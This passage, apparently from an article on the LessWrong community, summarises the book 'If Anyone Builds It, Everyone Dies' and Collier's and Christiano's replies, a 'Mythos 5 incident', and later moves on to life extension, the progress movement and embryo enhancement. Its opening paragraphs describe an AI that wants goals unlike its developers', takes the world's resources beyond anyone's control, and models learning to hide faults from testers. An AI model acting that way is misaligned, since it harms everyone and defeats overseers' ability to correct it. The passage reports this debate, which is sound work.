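Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. They argue that developers train modern AI rather than design it piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly what it will want. As in Yudkowsky's earlier comparison with evolution, a trained AI could want something that resembled its developers' goal only during training. If it were much more capable than people, it would use the world's resources to get what it wanted, and nobody could stop it. The book proposes a treaty under which nobody could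 own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

Clara Collier, who edits *Asterisk*, objected that the book's argument depends on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly, an assumption the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, developers have many chances to notice a bad goal and correct their methods. Christiano had made the same argument in 2022, and it goes back to the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

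The Mythos 5 incident supports the book's claim that developers don't reliably get the behaviour they want. But it was also the kind of warning Christiano expected, because researchers could replay the attack and test newer models for the same fault. Such warnings help only if developers have time to act on them and models don't learn to hide the fault, and the evidence on both points is worrying.

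### Life extension, enhancement and progress

Most work on the older transhumanist subjects now happens elsewhere. People who want to slow ageing can join a biotechnology company. Altos Labs, which studies how to rejuvenate cells, started in 2022 with $3 billion, and Sam Altman put $180 million into another such company, Retro Biosciences. Members have become more optimistic about very long lives (see the last row of the table). AI may be part of the reason, since someone who expects a superhuman AI by 2040 can hope it will cure ageing.

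The "progress" movement is a more moderate successor to the extropians' interest in progress. It studies how technology and industry raised living standards and how to keep raising them. Jason Crawford, who often posts his essays on LessWrong, helped launch a separate Progress Forum in 2022. The movement has held its annual conference at Lighthaven, a group of buildings in Berkeley that belongs to the organisation behind LessWrong.

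LessWrong members still discuss human enhancement. Respondents to the 2024 survey said they would pay a median of $20,000 for five extra IQ points. A member who writes about screening embryos for genetic traits told the site's team in 2023 that these posts had received unusually good discussion. In 2025, the long post "How to Make Superbabies" argued that editing many genes in an embryo could produce healthier and much more intelligent people.

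Some of its supporters care about enhancement because of AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the mathematicians who left MIRI, now works on ways to choose or edit the genes of future children, partly because he hopes much smarter people could solve alignment. Yudkowsky also favours making people smarter for this reason. But a child born in 2030 would be only ten in 2040, the median date members gave for the Singularity, so the plan needs something like the halt MIRI is asking for.
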